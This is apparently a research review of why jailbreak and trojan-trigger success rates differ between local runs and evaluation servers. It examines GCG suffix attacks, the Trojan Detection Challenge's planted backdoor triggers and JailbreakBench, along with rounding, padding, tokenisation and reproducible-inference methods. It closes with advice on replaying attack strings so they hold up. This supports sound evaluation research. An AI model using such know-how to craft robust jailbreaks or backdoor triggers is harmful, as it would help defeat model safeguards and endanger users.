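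Those rates apply when ordinary floating-point software also measures the size of the change, which adds another rounding error that favours the attacker. When Jin and colleagues used a strict upper bound on the size instead, they found fewer violations, but still some. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius did not reliably prevent attacks, because the error grows with the number of inputs and operations. In some cases, attacks succeeded even after they reduced the radius by 0.1.

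Their attack resembles PrecisionDiff more than ordinary GCG, because both deliberately search for inputs where rounding can change the result. Standard gradient attacks on images could not find the narrowest violations, some of which were inside the radius by a margin that showed only in the thirteenth decimal place. Tiny errors that are harmless on typical inputs can still matter on inputs chosen because they are close to a boundary. A GCG search that stops at its first success may choose such inputs by accident, but far less precisely.

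### The missing measurement for ordinary GCG strings

No published study appears to have measured the smallest margins of ordinary GCG strings, or how often these strings flip when only the batch size changes. PrecisionDiff comes closest, but it compares precision formats and selects inputs on which they disagree.

Researchers could use some existing large collections of strings for this. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) optimised 1,200 GCG strings on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, each for a single harmful request, then combined them with other requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. The strings varied widely in strength, but most also worked on some requests other than their own. This gives reason to doubt that nearly all of them sit just past the boundary, although the test was lenient because a string could count as general if it worked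 on as few as 2% of the requests. Success on other requests is also not direct evidence about the weakest token in the original target.

Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with strings optimised on open models. Moving to a different model changes the logits far more than rounding does, so these results also show that some optimised attacks can tolerate changes much larger than rounding error. But the team optimised those strings on several requests and several models at once, which favours strings that survive a change of conditions. The strings in the trojan track were built to force one exact sequence on one model, so they had not been tested in this way.

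## Why local and leaderboard scores differ

The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge hid 1,000 trojans in each of two open Pythia language models, which have 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each trojan linked a trigger, often an innocent-looking sentence, to one of 100 target strings, each with ten triggers. In an example from Straznickas and colleagues, a remark about investing in the company Magic Leap made the model write a Linux command that tampers with a system file.

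Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge received all 100 targets but the triggers for only 20 of them. For each of the other 80, they were asked to submit 20 triggers as text, each 5 to 50 tokens long. A full entry for one model therefore contained 1,600 strings, twice the number of hidden triggers.

The ranking averaged two scores, recall and the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR). Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones, and no team scored above 17%. REASR measured whether the submitted triggers made the model produce the target, even if they weren't the planted ones.

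Straznickas and colleagues, from the research group Confirm Labs, won the contest for the smaller model and came second for the larger one. They lost two or three points of REASR on the leaderboards, which lowered their combined score by 1 to 1.5 points. They blamed this loss on differing batch sizes in FP16, a problem they called "fixable".

### How many strings failed

A score of 97% doesn't mean that 3% of the strings failed, because the leaderboard gave partial credit. The organisers had first planned to require an exact match. When the development phase opened, Mantas Mazeika, a co-organiser and the lead author of HarmBench, announced a switch to BLEU, a measure of the overlap between two texts that runs from 0 to 1. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, give the formula:

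$$\mathrm{REASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{BLEU}(G_i, T_i)$$

$T_i$ is the target, and $G_i$ is the text the model generates from the $i$-th trigger under greedy decoding, cut to the target's length in characters. BLEU computes the share of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the target, separately for each length. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short.

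The credit lost in a failure depends on where the output goes wrong. The table shows this loss for a ten-word target and a ten-word output. A three-point loss over 1,600 strings equals the full credit for 48 of them, so the number of failures needed to produce it, shown in the last column, is 48 divided by the credit lost per failure.

| What the model got wrong | BLEU | Credit lost | Failures needed to lose 3 points |
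|---|---|---|---|
| Every word | 0 | 1 | 48 |
| Everything after the fourth word | 0.26 | 0.74 | 65 |
| Only the fifth word | 0.66 | 0.34 | 140 |
| Only the last word | 0.88 | 0.12 | 400 |

A score of 97% therefore means at least about 48 failures, and 98% at least about 32. The true numbers could be several times higher. The second row is probably closest to a typical failure, because one wrong token tends to change the text that follows.

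Even the size of the gap is slightly uncertain. Maloyan and colleagues, who worked only on the smaller model, list the winning team's REASR as 98.7%. If this is the score that Straznickas and colleagues report as 98%, the gap on that model was 1.3 points, and as few as 21 failed strings could explain it.

### What ran on the server

On 1 November 2023, hours before the test phase of the Trojan Detection Challenge began, Mazeika (2023) warned entrants in *TDC 2023 Update* that the evaluation server was generating different text than their own machines. He compared the problem to how vLLM and Hugging Face's software can choose different tokens under greedy decoding because their implementations and kernels differ. The server ran vLLM 0.1.7 for all models, while the challenge's starter kit installed Hugging Face Transformers 4.31.0 for the trojan track.

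An entrant who used the kit as supplied therefore had a different engine from the server's, whatever the batch sizes were. That difference could explain the score gap instead of the team's explanation or together with it, because changing either the engine or the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. Neither Mazeika's message nor the kit's software list gives the server's number format or batch size, so the FP16 part of the diagnosis also depends on the team's own account.

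Mazeika offered entrants two ways to imitate the server. They could run the evaluation program on Modal, the cloud service the organisers used, or build a container, a packaged copy of the server's software, on their own machines. A container fixes the software versions but not the GPU type or how the engine groups requests into batches. Mazeika wrote that the mismatch affected the red-teaming track most. Longer answers may give two runs more chances to diverge, which would explain this, though he did not give this reason.

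During the test phase, teams received a score for each submission but not the generated texts, so a team that lost three points could not see which triggers had failed or what the model had written instead.

The best support for the batch-size explanation is a comparison that didn't involve the server. Maloyan and colleagues describe a search that ran in FP16. A small fraction of the triggers it found no longer forced their targets in batch mode, so a filter regenerated the output for every trigger in batch mode and discarded the triggers that failed. They don't name the team that ran the search, but it was probably Straznickas and colleagues, whose starting method they describe just before it. The filter may also be what "fixable" refers to.

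This kind of filter covers only the batch sizes and software it runs with. If the team applied it before the final submission, the strings that still failed must have done so for another reason, such as a different batch size or vLLM's kernels. If the team added it afterwards, using it earlier might have saved most of the lost points.

Another entrant, Anshuman Suri, did not report any such gap. His *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* describes a GCG search that at first stopped as soon as a trigger worked, the practice most likely to leave strings with thin margins. He puts his success rate at close to 100%. His combined score of 56 and recall of about 13 imply a REASR of about 99%. Because both scores are rounded, the true REASR could be from about 97.5% to 100%, too wide a range to tell whether his success rate dropped on the server.

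On 27 December 2023, in another *TDC 2023 Update*, Mazeika released the held-out data and models needed to run the starter kit's local evaluation. Anyone with a set of submitted triggers could then have changed only the batch size to test its effect. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the explanation for the lost points is still the team's own diagnosis.

### Local and hosted runs in JailbreakBench

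In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues found a similar gap of at most 1–3% between local runs and Together AI's hosted models. With 100 behaviours, that is a net change of one to three verdicts.

JailbreakBench's library runs local models with vLLM, which batches requests, so local runs are not a batch-free reference. A user who runs it twice on the same machine with the same list of prompts will often get the same batches, and so the same rounding. Results can therefore vary negligibly between runs on each machine and still differ between machines.

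The leaderboard shown in the paper lists the date, target model, any defence, the attack, the access the attacker needs, the average number of queries and the success rate, but not the number format or batch size. However, each entry links to its artifacts, which contain the prompt, response and verdict for each behaviour. Another researcher can send the same prompt to a different machine, check whether the response changes, and rerun the judge on the original response. Entrants in the trojan track's test phase couldn't compare their outputs with the server's in this way.

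### Causes that can pass for rounding

#### Padding in mixed batches

Software often stores a batch as a rectangular table with one row per prompt. If the prompts have different lengths, it fills the shorter rows with padding tokens. It must then mask the padding out of attention and number the real tokens as if the padding weren't there. If either step goes wrong, the model in effect receives a different prompt. The fault appears only when prompts of different lengths share a batch, so it's easy to mistake for a rounding effect.

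*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing attacks, compared batched responses from Llama 3.1 8B with responses generated one prompt at a time, up to 256 tokens. When Hugging Face's standard generation function ran prompts of different lengths in the same batch, only 19% of the responses matched those generated one at a time. A replacement function written for such batches raised the share to 71%. According to the paper, the differences with the standard function were much larger than numerical precision could explain.

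The team's code change made 52% of responses match that had previously differed, so most of the apparent batch effect came from the implementation. Another 29% still differed, and rounding plausibly explains many of those cases. These percentages count any difference in the text, and many such differences would not change whether a response is judged a refusal.

Padding could also have affected the trojan track. GCG keeps its attack string at a fixed length while it swaps tokens, so the candidates in one search step need no padding. But the finished triggers could be 5 to 50 tokens long, and a test that batched triggers of different lengths would have to pad the shorter ones. Padding might have caused some of the failures that Maloyan and colleagues attributed to FP16, though there is no direct evidence of this.

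#### Text that turns into other tokens

A GCG search edits token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens, but a leaderboard or chat service usually accepts text. When the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, processes that text, it may not produce the same IDs. Suppose a vocabulary contains "help", "ful" and "helpful", the user's request ends in "help", and the attack string begins with "ful". On its own, the attack string converts to text and back unchanged. When it follows the request, the tokeniser merges "help" and "ful" into "helpful", and the model receives a sequence that the search never tested.

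The common GCG filter misses such merges because it checks only the attack string by itself. AdversariaLLM's filter tokenises the whole conversation. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, it caught 2% more sequences that are impossible to type than existing filters. At least one such sequence appeared in 94% of the runs, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were impossible to type.

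Entrants in the trojan track submitted text, so a trigger that worked only as token IDs would have scored 100% locally and failed on the server. A team could rule this out by converting its triggers to text and back to token IDs before the local test.

#### Templates that change by themselves

Chat models expect a template with special tokens around each turn, and AdversariaLLM found that some models on Hugging Face have templates that differ from their developers' own. Some templates also insert the current date, so a researcher who repeats an evaluation the next day sends the model a different prompt without editing anything, and the changed answers look like numerical noise. The AdversariaLLM toolbox stores the full sequence of token IDs for every step, partly to make such prompt changes visible.

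#### Compressed or replaced models

A hosting company may compress a model's weights to save memory. Beyer and colleagues saw a 6-point drop with 8-bit weights, which is larger than either gap discussed here. A company can also start serving a different model under the same name. Chao and colleagues list attacks on evolving commercial services among the reasons much jailbreak research isn't reproducible.

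The Trojan Detection Challenge changed its models between the development and test phases. Mazeika told entrants that the test phase had new trojaned models, trained with fewer negative examples, and that methods might get a lower REASR on them. The difference between a team's local score from the development phase and its leaderboard score from the test phase would therefore include the effect of this change.

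#### Length limits and judges

Length limits mattered a good deal in HarmBench's tests, and they can differ between two systems if one counts tokens and the other characters, or if one uses a default that nobody noticed.

Judges can produce larger gaps than any of the other causes. Chao and colleagues measured how often six judges counted harmless responses as successful attacks and how often they missed harmful ones. The phrase-matching rule counted 64.2% of harmless responses as successful attacks and missed 9.1% of harmful ones. For Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, the rates were 9.0% and 60.9%. If half of the responses in a test are harmful and these error rates apply, the rule would report a success rate of about 78% and Llama Guard about 24% for the same responses.

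Scoring only a sample of the responses by hand introduces sampling error. In the red-teaming track, the organisers read a random 500 of the 2,500 test cases from each of the top ten entries, with three people labelling each case. The standard error of the measured success rate was therefore up to about 2 points. One sample of this size was too small to reliably detect a numerical effect of 2 or 3 points.

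The two cases leave different causes open:

| Possible cause | Trojan track | JailbreakBench, local against hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | The team's own explanation | Possible |
| Different engine or GPU | Possible, since the server ran vLLM | Possible |
| Padding | Possible, since triggers varied in length | Possible |
| Strings that turn into other tokens | Possible, since entrants submitted text | Unlikely, since both runs start from text |
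| Chat template | No, since Pythia models don't use one | Possible |
| Compressed weights | Possible, but nothing points to it | Possible |
| Replaced model | Only if the team compared different phases | Possible |
| Response length | No, since the scorer cut outputs to the target's length | Unlikely, since the library standardises decoding |
| Judge | No, since BLEU is a fixed formula | Possible |

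### What the 28% in AdversariaLLM compares

AdversariaLLM also reports that corrections to the code raised attack success by up to 28%. That figure is about ten times the gap in the trojan track, but the two measure different things.

The comparison used two versions of a GCG search on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, with all of HarmBench's requests except those about copyright. Both versions used the same weights, requests and attack algorithm. Each ran its own search and tested its current string on the model at every step, and a request counted as broken if any of these strings worked. The figure therefore measures how much better the corrected search finds attacks, not how many finished strings would fail on another machine.

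According to the paper's introduction, the 28% gain came from fixes to token filtering, chat templates and batched generation. According to its more detailed account, the gain came from correcting tokenisation errors, including misplaced whitespace and end-of-turn tokens. It is unclear from either passage whether the 28% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points.

*Position*, an earlier paper co-written by AdversariaLLM's corresponding author, Tim Beyer, may explain the gap. It reports that the leading whitespace token discussed earlier raised GCG's success on the same model by exactly 28 points. If both papers describe the same effect, the 28% is in percentage points, and one missing token accounts for most of it and rounding for none.

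Two versions of GCG differed even more in the trojan track. Maloyan and colleagues list a REASR of 6.8% for the original public code and 98.7% for the winning team's version. Part of that difference comes from better settings and starting points rather than bug fixes. Suri's combined score, for example, rose from about 20 to about 30 when he started the search from known triggers. Someone who downloads "GCG" and gets a lower success rate than a paper reports should therefore suspect the search first. Rounding becomes a serious possibility when the same strings get different test results.

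### Finding the cause of a gap

A researcher with a fixed set of attack strings and access to both systems, or to a good copy of the server, can separate these causes using five checks. The order matters because an early difference, such as a changed template, would also alter the results of most later checks.

1. **Compare the token IDs.** Save the exact sequence that each system passes to its model, including the template and special tokens. If the sequences differ, the model received different prompts, and this needs fixing before any test of rounding. If they match, the gap doesn't come from the template, an inserted date, a missing system message or a string that turned into other tokens. A hosted service may reveal only the number of prompt tokens. Different numbers prove that the prompts differ, but equal numbers don't prove that they match.

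2. **Compare the logits for the first generated token.** Run each prompt alone on both systems. The model hasn't written anything yet, so a diverging answer can't enlarge the difference. In the small Qwen model described earlier, batching rarely moved the top-two margin by more than 0.047 in FP16 or 0.375 in BF16. Another engine or GPU may move it further. Differences of several whole units point to other weights, heavy compression or wrongly numbered tokens, while differences of a few rounding steps make these unlikely. Mild compression is harder to exclude, because its effect can be about as large as BF16 rounding. For a forced string, it's worth feeding in the target and comparing the logits at every target token, since the first token may have a wide margin and the ninth a narrow one.

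3. **Compare batch size 1 with batch size N on one system.** Run each setting twice to make sure that it repeats itself. Then fill the batch with N copies of the same prompt, which need no padding. Copies are good enough for this purpose because Cankaya found that the wording of the other sequences in a batch made no difference. If the copies give another result than the single prompt, batch size matters on this system. If they agree with it but a batch of mixed lengths doesn't, padding is the likely cause. If nothing changes, this clears batch size N for these prompts, but not other batch sizes.

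4. **Repeat the comparison in FP32.** Every FP16 or BF16 weight has an exact equivalent in FP32, so the conversion doesn't alter the model. If the difference between batch sizes disappears, rounding caused it. A padding error would survive the change, as would a wrong template. If the difference stays about the same, rounding is not the main cause. The FP32 result needn't match either of the 16-bit results, so it can't replace a test in the leaderboard's own format.

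5. **Run the judge on fixed responses.** Give one judge the saved responses from both systems, and give each system's judge the same set of texts. If two judges disagree on identical text, or one judge disagrees with itself, at least part of the gap comes from the scoring. If all the verdicts on identical text agree, the gap comes from the responses. This check doesn't depend on the others, so a researcher who has both sets of responses may prefer to start with it.

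The FP32 check in the trojan track would have fit in memory. The larger Pythia model takes up about 28 GB in FP32, and Straznickas and colleagues timed their attacks on a 40 GB GPU. The fifth check is unnecessary in this track because BLEU always gives the same score to the same text.

To test the team's diagnosis, someone could convert the 1,600 submitted strings for one model to token IDs once, then generate the outputs in FP16 with both Hugging Face's software and vLLM 0.1.7. Each engine would run the strings one at a time and in batches of equal-length strings. If the strings failed only in batches with both engines, the team would be right about batch size. If they failed in vLLM even when run alone, the change of engine would be the better explanation. If they failed only in batches of mixed lengths, that would suggest padding was the cause.

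Most of these checks are impossible with a hosted model. Users of Together AI could compare token counts and rerun the judge, but they can't set the batch size or switch the server to FP32. Some services return log-probabilities for the top few tokens, which would allow a rough version of the second check. A researcher who has saved every prompt and response may therefore still be unable to identify the cause of a gap of one to three verdicts between a local and a hosted run.

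## Making model outputs reproducible

If the leaderboard server in the Trojan Detection Challenge had computed the same logits as the team's own machine, every trigger that worked locally would have worked there too. The easiest way to get identical logits is to copy the server's settings. Other methods change the arithmetic so that some settings no longer affect the logits, but they run slower or use more memory.

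### Matching the configuration

In Cankaya's tests, ordinary engines repeated an unchanged computation bit for bit. Two laboratories can therefore get identical answers without special software if they use the same number format, batch size, padding, GPU type, software versions and GPU driver. The driver matters because some programs ship without finished machine code, which the driver produces when the program loads. Yang and colleagues warn that a driver update can change the last bits of a result even though the program is the same.

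Batch size is the hardest setting to reproduce because the serving engine adds requests as they arrive and drops them as they finish, so a GPU with a limit of 32 sequences often processes fewer. Batch size varies less when all the prompts are available at the start, as they are in most attack evaluations. Gond and colleagues built a system that recomputes tokens affected by batching. It typically recomputed less than 2% of tokens when they submitted all requests together and more than 6% when requests arrived over time, which they attributed to batch sizes being steadier in the first case.

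Running one prompt at a time prevents batch size from affecting the results, but only if everyone comparing results does it. If a researcher tests strings one at a time and a leaderboard runs them in batches, their results can still differ. Running prompts singly is also slow. In another of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server produced 845 tokens per second for 10 simultaneous requests and 931 for 11, so the eleventh request barely slowed the others. Running prompts singly gives up nearly all of the speed gained from batching. Even when both sides run prompts singly, results can differ if the engine reuses a stored KV cache for a shared opening in one run and recomputes it in the other.

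#### Seeds and deterministic settings

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so fixing the random seed has no effect on it. When the software samples, the same random number can still select a different token if rounding has shifted the probabilities.

With its "deterministic" setting on, PyTorch avoids certain operations that can give different results when the same computation runs twice. But multiplying a matrix by one row and multiplying it by 32 rows are different computations, so the setting doesn't provide batch invariance.

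A framework's deterministic mode doesn't guarantee the same results on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper about a training run that outsiders can audit, describes the mode as a guarantee for one machine and environment. The documentation of Microsoft's *RepDL*, a software library for reproducible computation, lists matrix multiplication, division and square roots among the PyTorch operations that can vary between devices even with deterministic mode on.

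### Computing in FP32

FP32's rounding steps are 8,192 times smaller than FP16's and 65,536 times smaller than BF16's. FP32 sums still differ in their last bits, but this can change the top token only if two tokens are almost exactly tied for first.

Ties that close occur in long answers. When Yuan and colleagues tested their two reasoning models on the hardest programming problems in FP32, 24% and 30% of the problems had answers that differed between at least two of the 12 configurations. The answers first diverged after about 5,800 and 3,800 tokens on average, far beyond the length limit of a typical attack evaluation.

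Short answers are less likely to diverge, but they still can. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's outputs diverged in FP32 on MATH500, they did so after about 1,500 tokens on average. On the easy programming problems, the average was 109 tokens, although outputs diverged on only 3.9% of the problems.

According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Both sets of results in a comparison need this extra memory and time, since scores from an FP32 run may not match those on an FP16 leaderboard.

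### Storing weights in 16 bits and computing in FP32

Yuan and colleagues designed LayerCast to reduce memory use. It stores the weights of the model's linear layers in BF16. When a layer needs a weight matrix, LayerCast converts that matrix to FP32 and does the multiplication in FP32, so the GPU never has to hold all the weights in FP32 at once. Storing the weights in BF16 loses nothing if the developers released the model in that format, but weights released in FP16 would lose up to three fraction bits.

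The team tested LayerCast on the reasoning version of Qwen with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32, using either two or four A100 GPUs. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across these six configurations.

| Test | BF16 | FP32 | LayerCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 36.7–53.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| MATH500 | 85.4–88.6% | 86.6–87.0% | 86.6–86.8% |
| Programming, easy | 69.8–74.2% | 73.1–73.6% | 73.1–74.2% |
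| Programming, medium | 27.2–32.0% | 30.1–30.6% | 29.6–30.6% |
| Programming, hard | 5.7–7.3% | 4.9–5.7% | 4.9–5.7% |

LayerCast was about as stable as FP32 and used 34% less memory. On MATH500, fewer than 3.4% of its answers diverged. Yuan and colleagues report no running times, so how much slower LayerCast is than BF16 is unclear. Yang and colleagues say its drawback is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the GPU can move data.

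A more recent method called HEAL also aims to avoid most of the FP32 computation. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) argues that answers differ between types of GPU mainly because kernels round their final results to 16 bits, not because of the arithmetic inside them. HEAL preserves more digits at these points, partly by using two FP16 calculations to retain precision that one would lose. The paper reports that HEAL matches FP32's reproducibility within the memory of a 16-bit model and cuts the extra time per token that FP32 needs by a factor of up to 6. Like FP32, HEAL reduces errors enough that most answers don't change, but it doesn't make the results bit-identical.

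### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order at every batch size, but the rounding stays as coarse as before. Thinking Machines wrote these kernels for the three operations whose sums can depend on batch size.

- **RMSNorm:** One core always adds up a token's whole list of numbers. This is inefficient for a small batch, but the work is then short anyway.
- **Matrix multiplication:** The kernel uses the same tile size and tensor-core instruction for every batch and never splits a sum between cores. This costs the most speed on very small batches.
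- **Attention:** The kernel cuts the KV cache into pieces of a fixed size instead of a number of pieces that depends on the batch. A cache of 1,000 entries always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The engine also puts new tokens into the cache before the kernel runs, so that it doesn't sum cached and new tokens separately.

Kernels of this kind made the 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman identical and removed all 22 label changes in Kadadekar's rerun.

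The attention kernel also processes a token the same way whether the model reads it as part of a longer text or has just generated it. This could remove the rounding difference between scoring a GCG target and generating it. If the search and the test both used batch-invariant kernels on the same GPU and software, a string that made every target token the most likely choice in the search should also do so in the test. Nobody appears to have tried this with GCG.

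#### What batch invariance costs

vLLM and SGLang have both adopted batch-invariant kernels as an option, according to Gond and colleagues. The timings below come from three teams. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on one GPU, using a demonstration built on vLLM. Gond and colleagues tested an early version of SGLang's deterministic mode (0.5.3rc0) with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Nvidia H100s. The third team, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, timed SGLang's batch-invariant operations with the same Qwen model on four Nvidia H20s.

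| Test | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, first version | 26 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Thinking Machines, improved attention kernel | 26 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Gond and colleagues, all requests submitted together | baseline | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| Gond and colleagues, median wait at 12 requests per second | 2.15 seconds | 4.64 seconds |
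| Gond and colleagues, median wait at 18 requests per second | 2.84 seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | baseline | 10–33% more time |

The waits at 18 requests per second are much longer because a slower server builds up a queue. An evaluation that submits all its prompts together has no queue of outside users, so the 24–36% figure is the better guide.

The teams' measurements differ more for matrix multiplication alone. Thinking Machines' kernels lost about 20% of the speed of cuBLAS in its own tests, while Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss with those kernels at one of the matrix sizes in Llama-3.1-8B. They explain that the kernels don't use several features of newer GPUs that cuBLAS uses. The loss therefore depends on the hardware and on how well the kernel is tuned for it, and newer versions may lose less speed.

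Even a large slowdown is acceptable for a final test. Answering each of HarmBench's 510 behaviours once, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer, takes at most about 261,000 tokens. With 11 simultaneous requests, Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second in SGLang's ordinary mode and 415 in its deterministic mode. At those speeds, the answers would take about 5 minutes in ordinary mode and 10 minutes in deterministic mode. The slowdown matters more when searching for attack strings, because a single string may need 256,000 passes through the model.

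Researchers have run batch-invariant kernels on several types of GPU. Kadadekar used vLLM's kernels on an H100, and Zhang and colleagues ran Thinking Machines' kernels in vLLM on Nvidia's L40S and RTX PRO 6000. Gond and colleagues cite a proposed change to vLLM's code for running DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, on eight H100s. None of the timings above are for the batch-invariant mode now built into vLLM.

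Two laboratories with batch-invariant kernels still need the same hardware and software, because batch invariance doesn't cover changes in either.

### Checking tokens after generating them

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request on a server, including those that don't need repeatable answers. In their test, only one of 11 requests needed repeatable answers, but the deterministic mode slowed all 11. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and checks them afterwards.

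The check relies on most ordinary kernels being position-invariant, meaning that they add numbers in the same order whenever the batch size is the same. LLM-42 therefore checks a fixed number of tokens at a time and adds dummy tokens if there are too few. Suppose the model has a confirmed token and generates three more. The checking pass reads all four and computes which token should follow each of them. If the three new tokens all match the results, LLM-42 keeps them and adds the fourth new token that the pass computed. If the first matches but the second doesn't, LLM-42 keeps the first, replaces the second with the token from the check, discards the third and continues from there.

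The system also replaces the KV cache entries for the checked tokens with the values from the checking pass, because small differences left by the fast kernels could otherwise change a later token. It processes the prompt without grouping it arbitrarily with other prompts, so that the first token is repeatable.

LLM-42 works because its fast kernels usually choose the same token as its check. When every request needed a repeatable answer, it recomputed 11% of tokens in a test with long scientific articles and at most 2.4% in seven other tests. When only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, it produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 of ordinary SGLang.

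An attack evaluation needs every answer to be repeatable, so it can't save time by leaving most requests unchecked. Even when checking every request, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of the eight tests and 6% slower in the other.

The LLM-42 prototype briefly pauses all requests on the server during each check, and requests that begin with the same text can't share a stored KV cache. It also doesn't remove the numerical differences between a GCG search and its final test, because reading a text and generating it use different orders of addition. The order also depends on how many tokens each check covers, so two laboratories would need to use the same number to be sure of getting the same answers.

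### Using a different number of GPUs

Large models often run on several GPUs with tensor parallelism, which divides each weight matrix between them. Some layers give each GPU different outputs to compute, so every sum stays on one GPU. Others divide the sums themselves. Each of $C$ GPUs multiplies its part of the input, $X_i$, by its part of the weights, $W_i$, and the GPUs then add their results:

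$$XW = \sum_{i=1}^{C} X_iW_i$$

Changing the number of GPUs changes where these sums break. With eight terms on two GPUs, each GPU might add four terms from left to right:

$$\big(((p_1+p_2)+p_3)+p_4\big)+\big(((p_5+p_6)+p_7)+p_8\big)$$

With four GPUs, each adds only two terms before they combine the results. Batch-invariant kernels can't prevent this because they fix the order of addition only within each GPU.

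Zhang and colleagues' solution, Tree-Based Invariant Kernels (TBIK), always adds in pairs:

$$\big((p_1+p_2)+(p_3+p_4)\big)+\big((p_5+p_6)+(p_7+p_8)\big)$$

One GPU can compute this whole expression, two can compute half each, and four can compute one pair each. The order of addition is the same in every case.

The team tested this on maths problems with 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They sampled tokens at random with fixed seeds. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, ordinary BF16 gave an average of 12 different answers per problem, one for every configuration. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to 7.87, and adding TBIK reduced it to 1.

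The middle figure, eight, is the sum of one answer each for one and two GPUs and three each for four and eight. The batch-invariant kernels removed the effect of batch size on one or two GPUs but not on four or eight, where the method of combining results across GPUs evidently still depended on it. Switching on batch-invariant kernels for a model spread over four GPUs may therefore not make its outputs independent of batch size.

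Using batch-invariant kernels and TBIK together added 22–63% to the running time on four H20 GPUs, though Zhang and colleagues expect further tuning to reduce this. For some models, pipeline parallelism is an alternative without this added running time. It gives each GPU a different set of layers without splitting any sum across GPUs, so changing the number of GPUs doesn't change the result. Models small enough for one GPU, like those in most attack research, don't have the problem of results varying with the number of GPUs.

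### Getting the same bits on different hardware

RepDL, from Microsoft Research, aims for identical results on any supported CPU or GPU. In *RepDL*, Xie, Zhang and Chen (2025) point out that different libraries and chips can return slightly different values for basic functions such as logarithms, so fixing the order of addition isn't enough. RepDL therefore uses correct rounding, which always returns the representable number closest to the exact result. It also fixes the order of every sum and switches off compiler options that would rearrange a formula.

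Xie and colleagues say that RepDL is mildly slower than ordinary libraries but give no measurements. By default, it computes each sum in order on a single core, which is efficient if there are more sums than cores. Their example is an image network running on an A100, which has 6,912 CUDA cores; some layers have at least 802,816 sums. A language model that generates one token for one prompt may have only 4,096 sums in a layer, so many cores would be idle and the slowdown could be larger.

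RepDL supports only FP32, so it has FP32's memory requirements. Xie and colleagues want to add 16-bit formats but say these are harder to support because tensor cores follow no common standard. Microsoft describes the library as a research project that is not meant for production and covers only some of PyTorch's functions.

Another approach makes the order of addition irrelevant. *CertiSum*, which deals with training, describes methods that keep a running total with enough bits to avoid rounding along the way. Xie and colleagues consider such methods too slow for deep learning, though some newer ones use fast matrix hardware.

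A leaderboard could also keep its existing kernels and let others check the results later. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that exactly reproduces an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications on a CPU. An entrant who doubted a score could in principle use it to check the server's arithmetic without owning the same GPU. They would still need to know the server's settings, and the check wouldn't make the local and leaderboard scores agree.

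### Reproducible scores and deployed models

A reproducible score may not describe the systems that people use. Gond and colleagues say that deterministic inference is largely confined to debugging and verification. If so, an evaluation that uses batch-invariant kernels or FP32 measures a configuration that few users encounter.

How much this matters depends on how the researcher chose the prompts, and it probably matters little for ordinary harmful requests. In Kadadekar's laptop study, batching changed the compliance rate by only 0.3 percentage points, and nothing suggests that a fixed order of addition favours refusal or compliance.

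Optimised strings are a harder case because using the same kernels can close the gap between a team's score and the leaderboard's without making the strings more robust. If the team finds its strings with batch-invariant kernels and the leaderboard runs them with the same kernels, all of them work, including any that depend on those kernels' order of addition and would fail on an ordinary server.

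Batch-invariant kernels can also hide rare successes. In the Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 answers used the less common wording at the first point where the answers differed. If a model complied with a harmful request that rarely, an evaluation with batch-invariant kernels would get the same result every time, most likely a refusal. Someone who sent the request 100 times to an ordinary server would have about a 55% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent.

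However, a run with ordinary kernels isn't necessarily more representative. Its result applies to one batch size on one machine, and a commercial service may use another GPU, another engine and a constantly changing batch. The advantage of the reproducible run is that other people can check it. Thinking Machines also warn against dismissing small numerical differences as harmless, since some come from bugs. When two runs should match to the last bit, differences caused by a padding error or a changed template can't be mistaken for rounding error.

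Reproducibility also helps when comparing a model with and without a defence, but it doesn't remove the effect of near-ties between tokens. A defence that adds a sentence to the system prompt changes all the logits slightly, so in some near-ties the model will choose the other token for reasons unrelated to safety. Even though both success rates would repeat exactly, a difference of one verdict between them could still be due to rounding.

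## Designing and reporting an attack evaluation

Finding an attack string with GCG takes a lot of compute, but rerunning it takes seconds. Authors can therefore rerun every string under several conditions before they publish a success rate.

### Replaying the finished strings

An author should replay the attack from saved text, not from the search's token IDs, and use the same chat template, engine, length limit and judge as the evaluator. A string that has only run inside the search has skipped the steps where tokens can merge or a template can change. If the organisers offer a copy of their evaluator, it's better to use that than to rebuild it, because a rebuilt version can differ in undocumented ways.

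The replay should cover batch size 1, the evaluator's batch size and one or two others. In Kadadekar's tests, most of the change appeared as soon as a prompt shared its batch with one other, so the most useful single test is to compare batch size 1 with any larger size. More sizes are needed because kernels can also change between two larger sizes. If the evaluator mixes prompts of different lengths, at least one replay should too, to catch padding errors.

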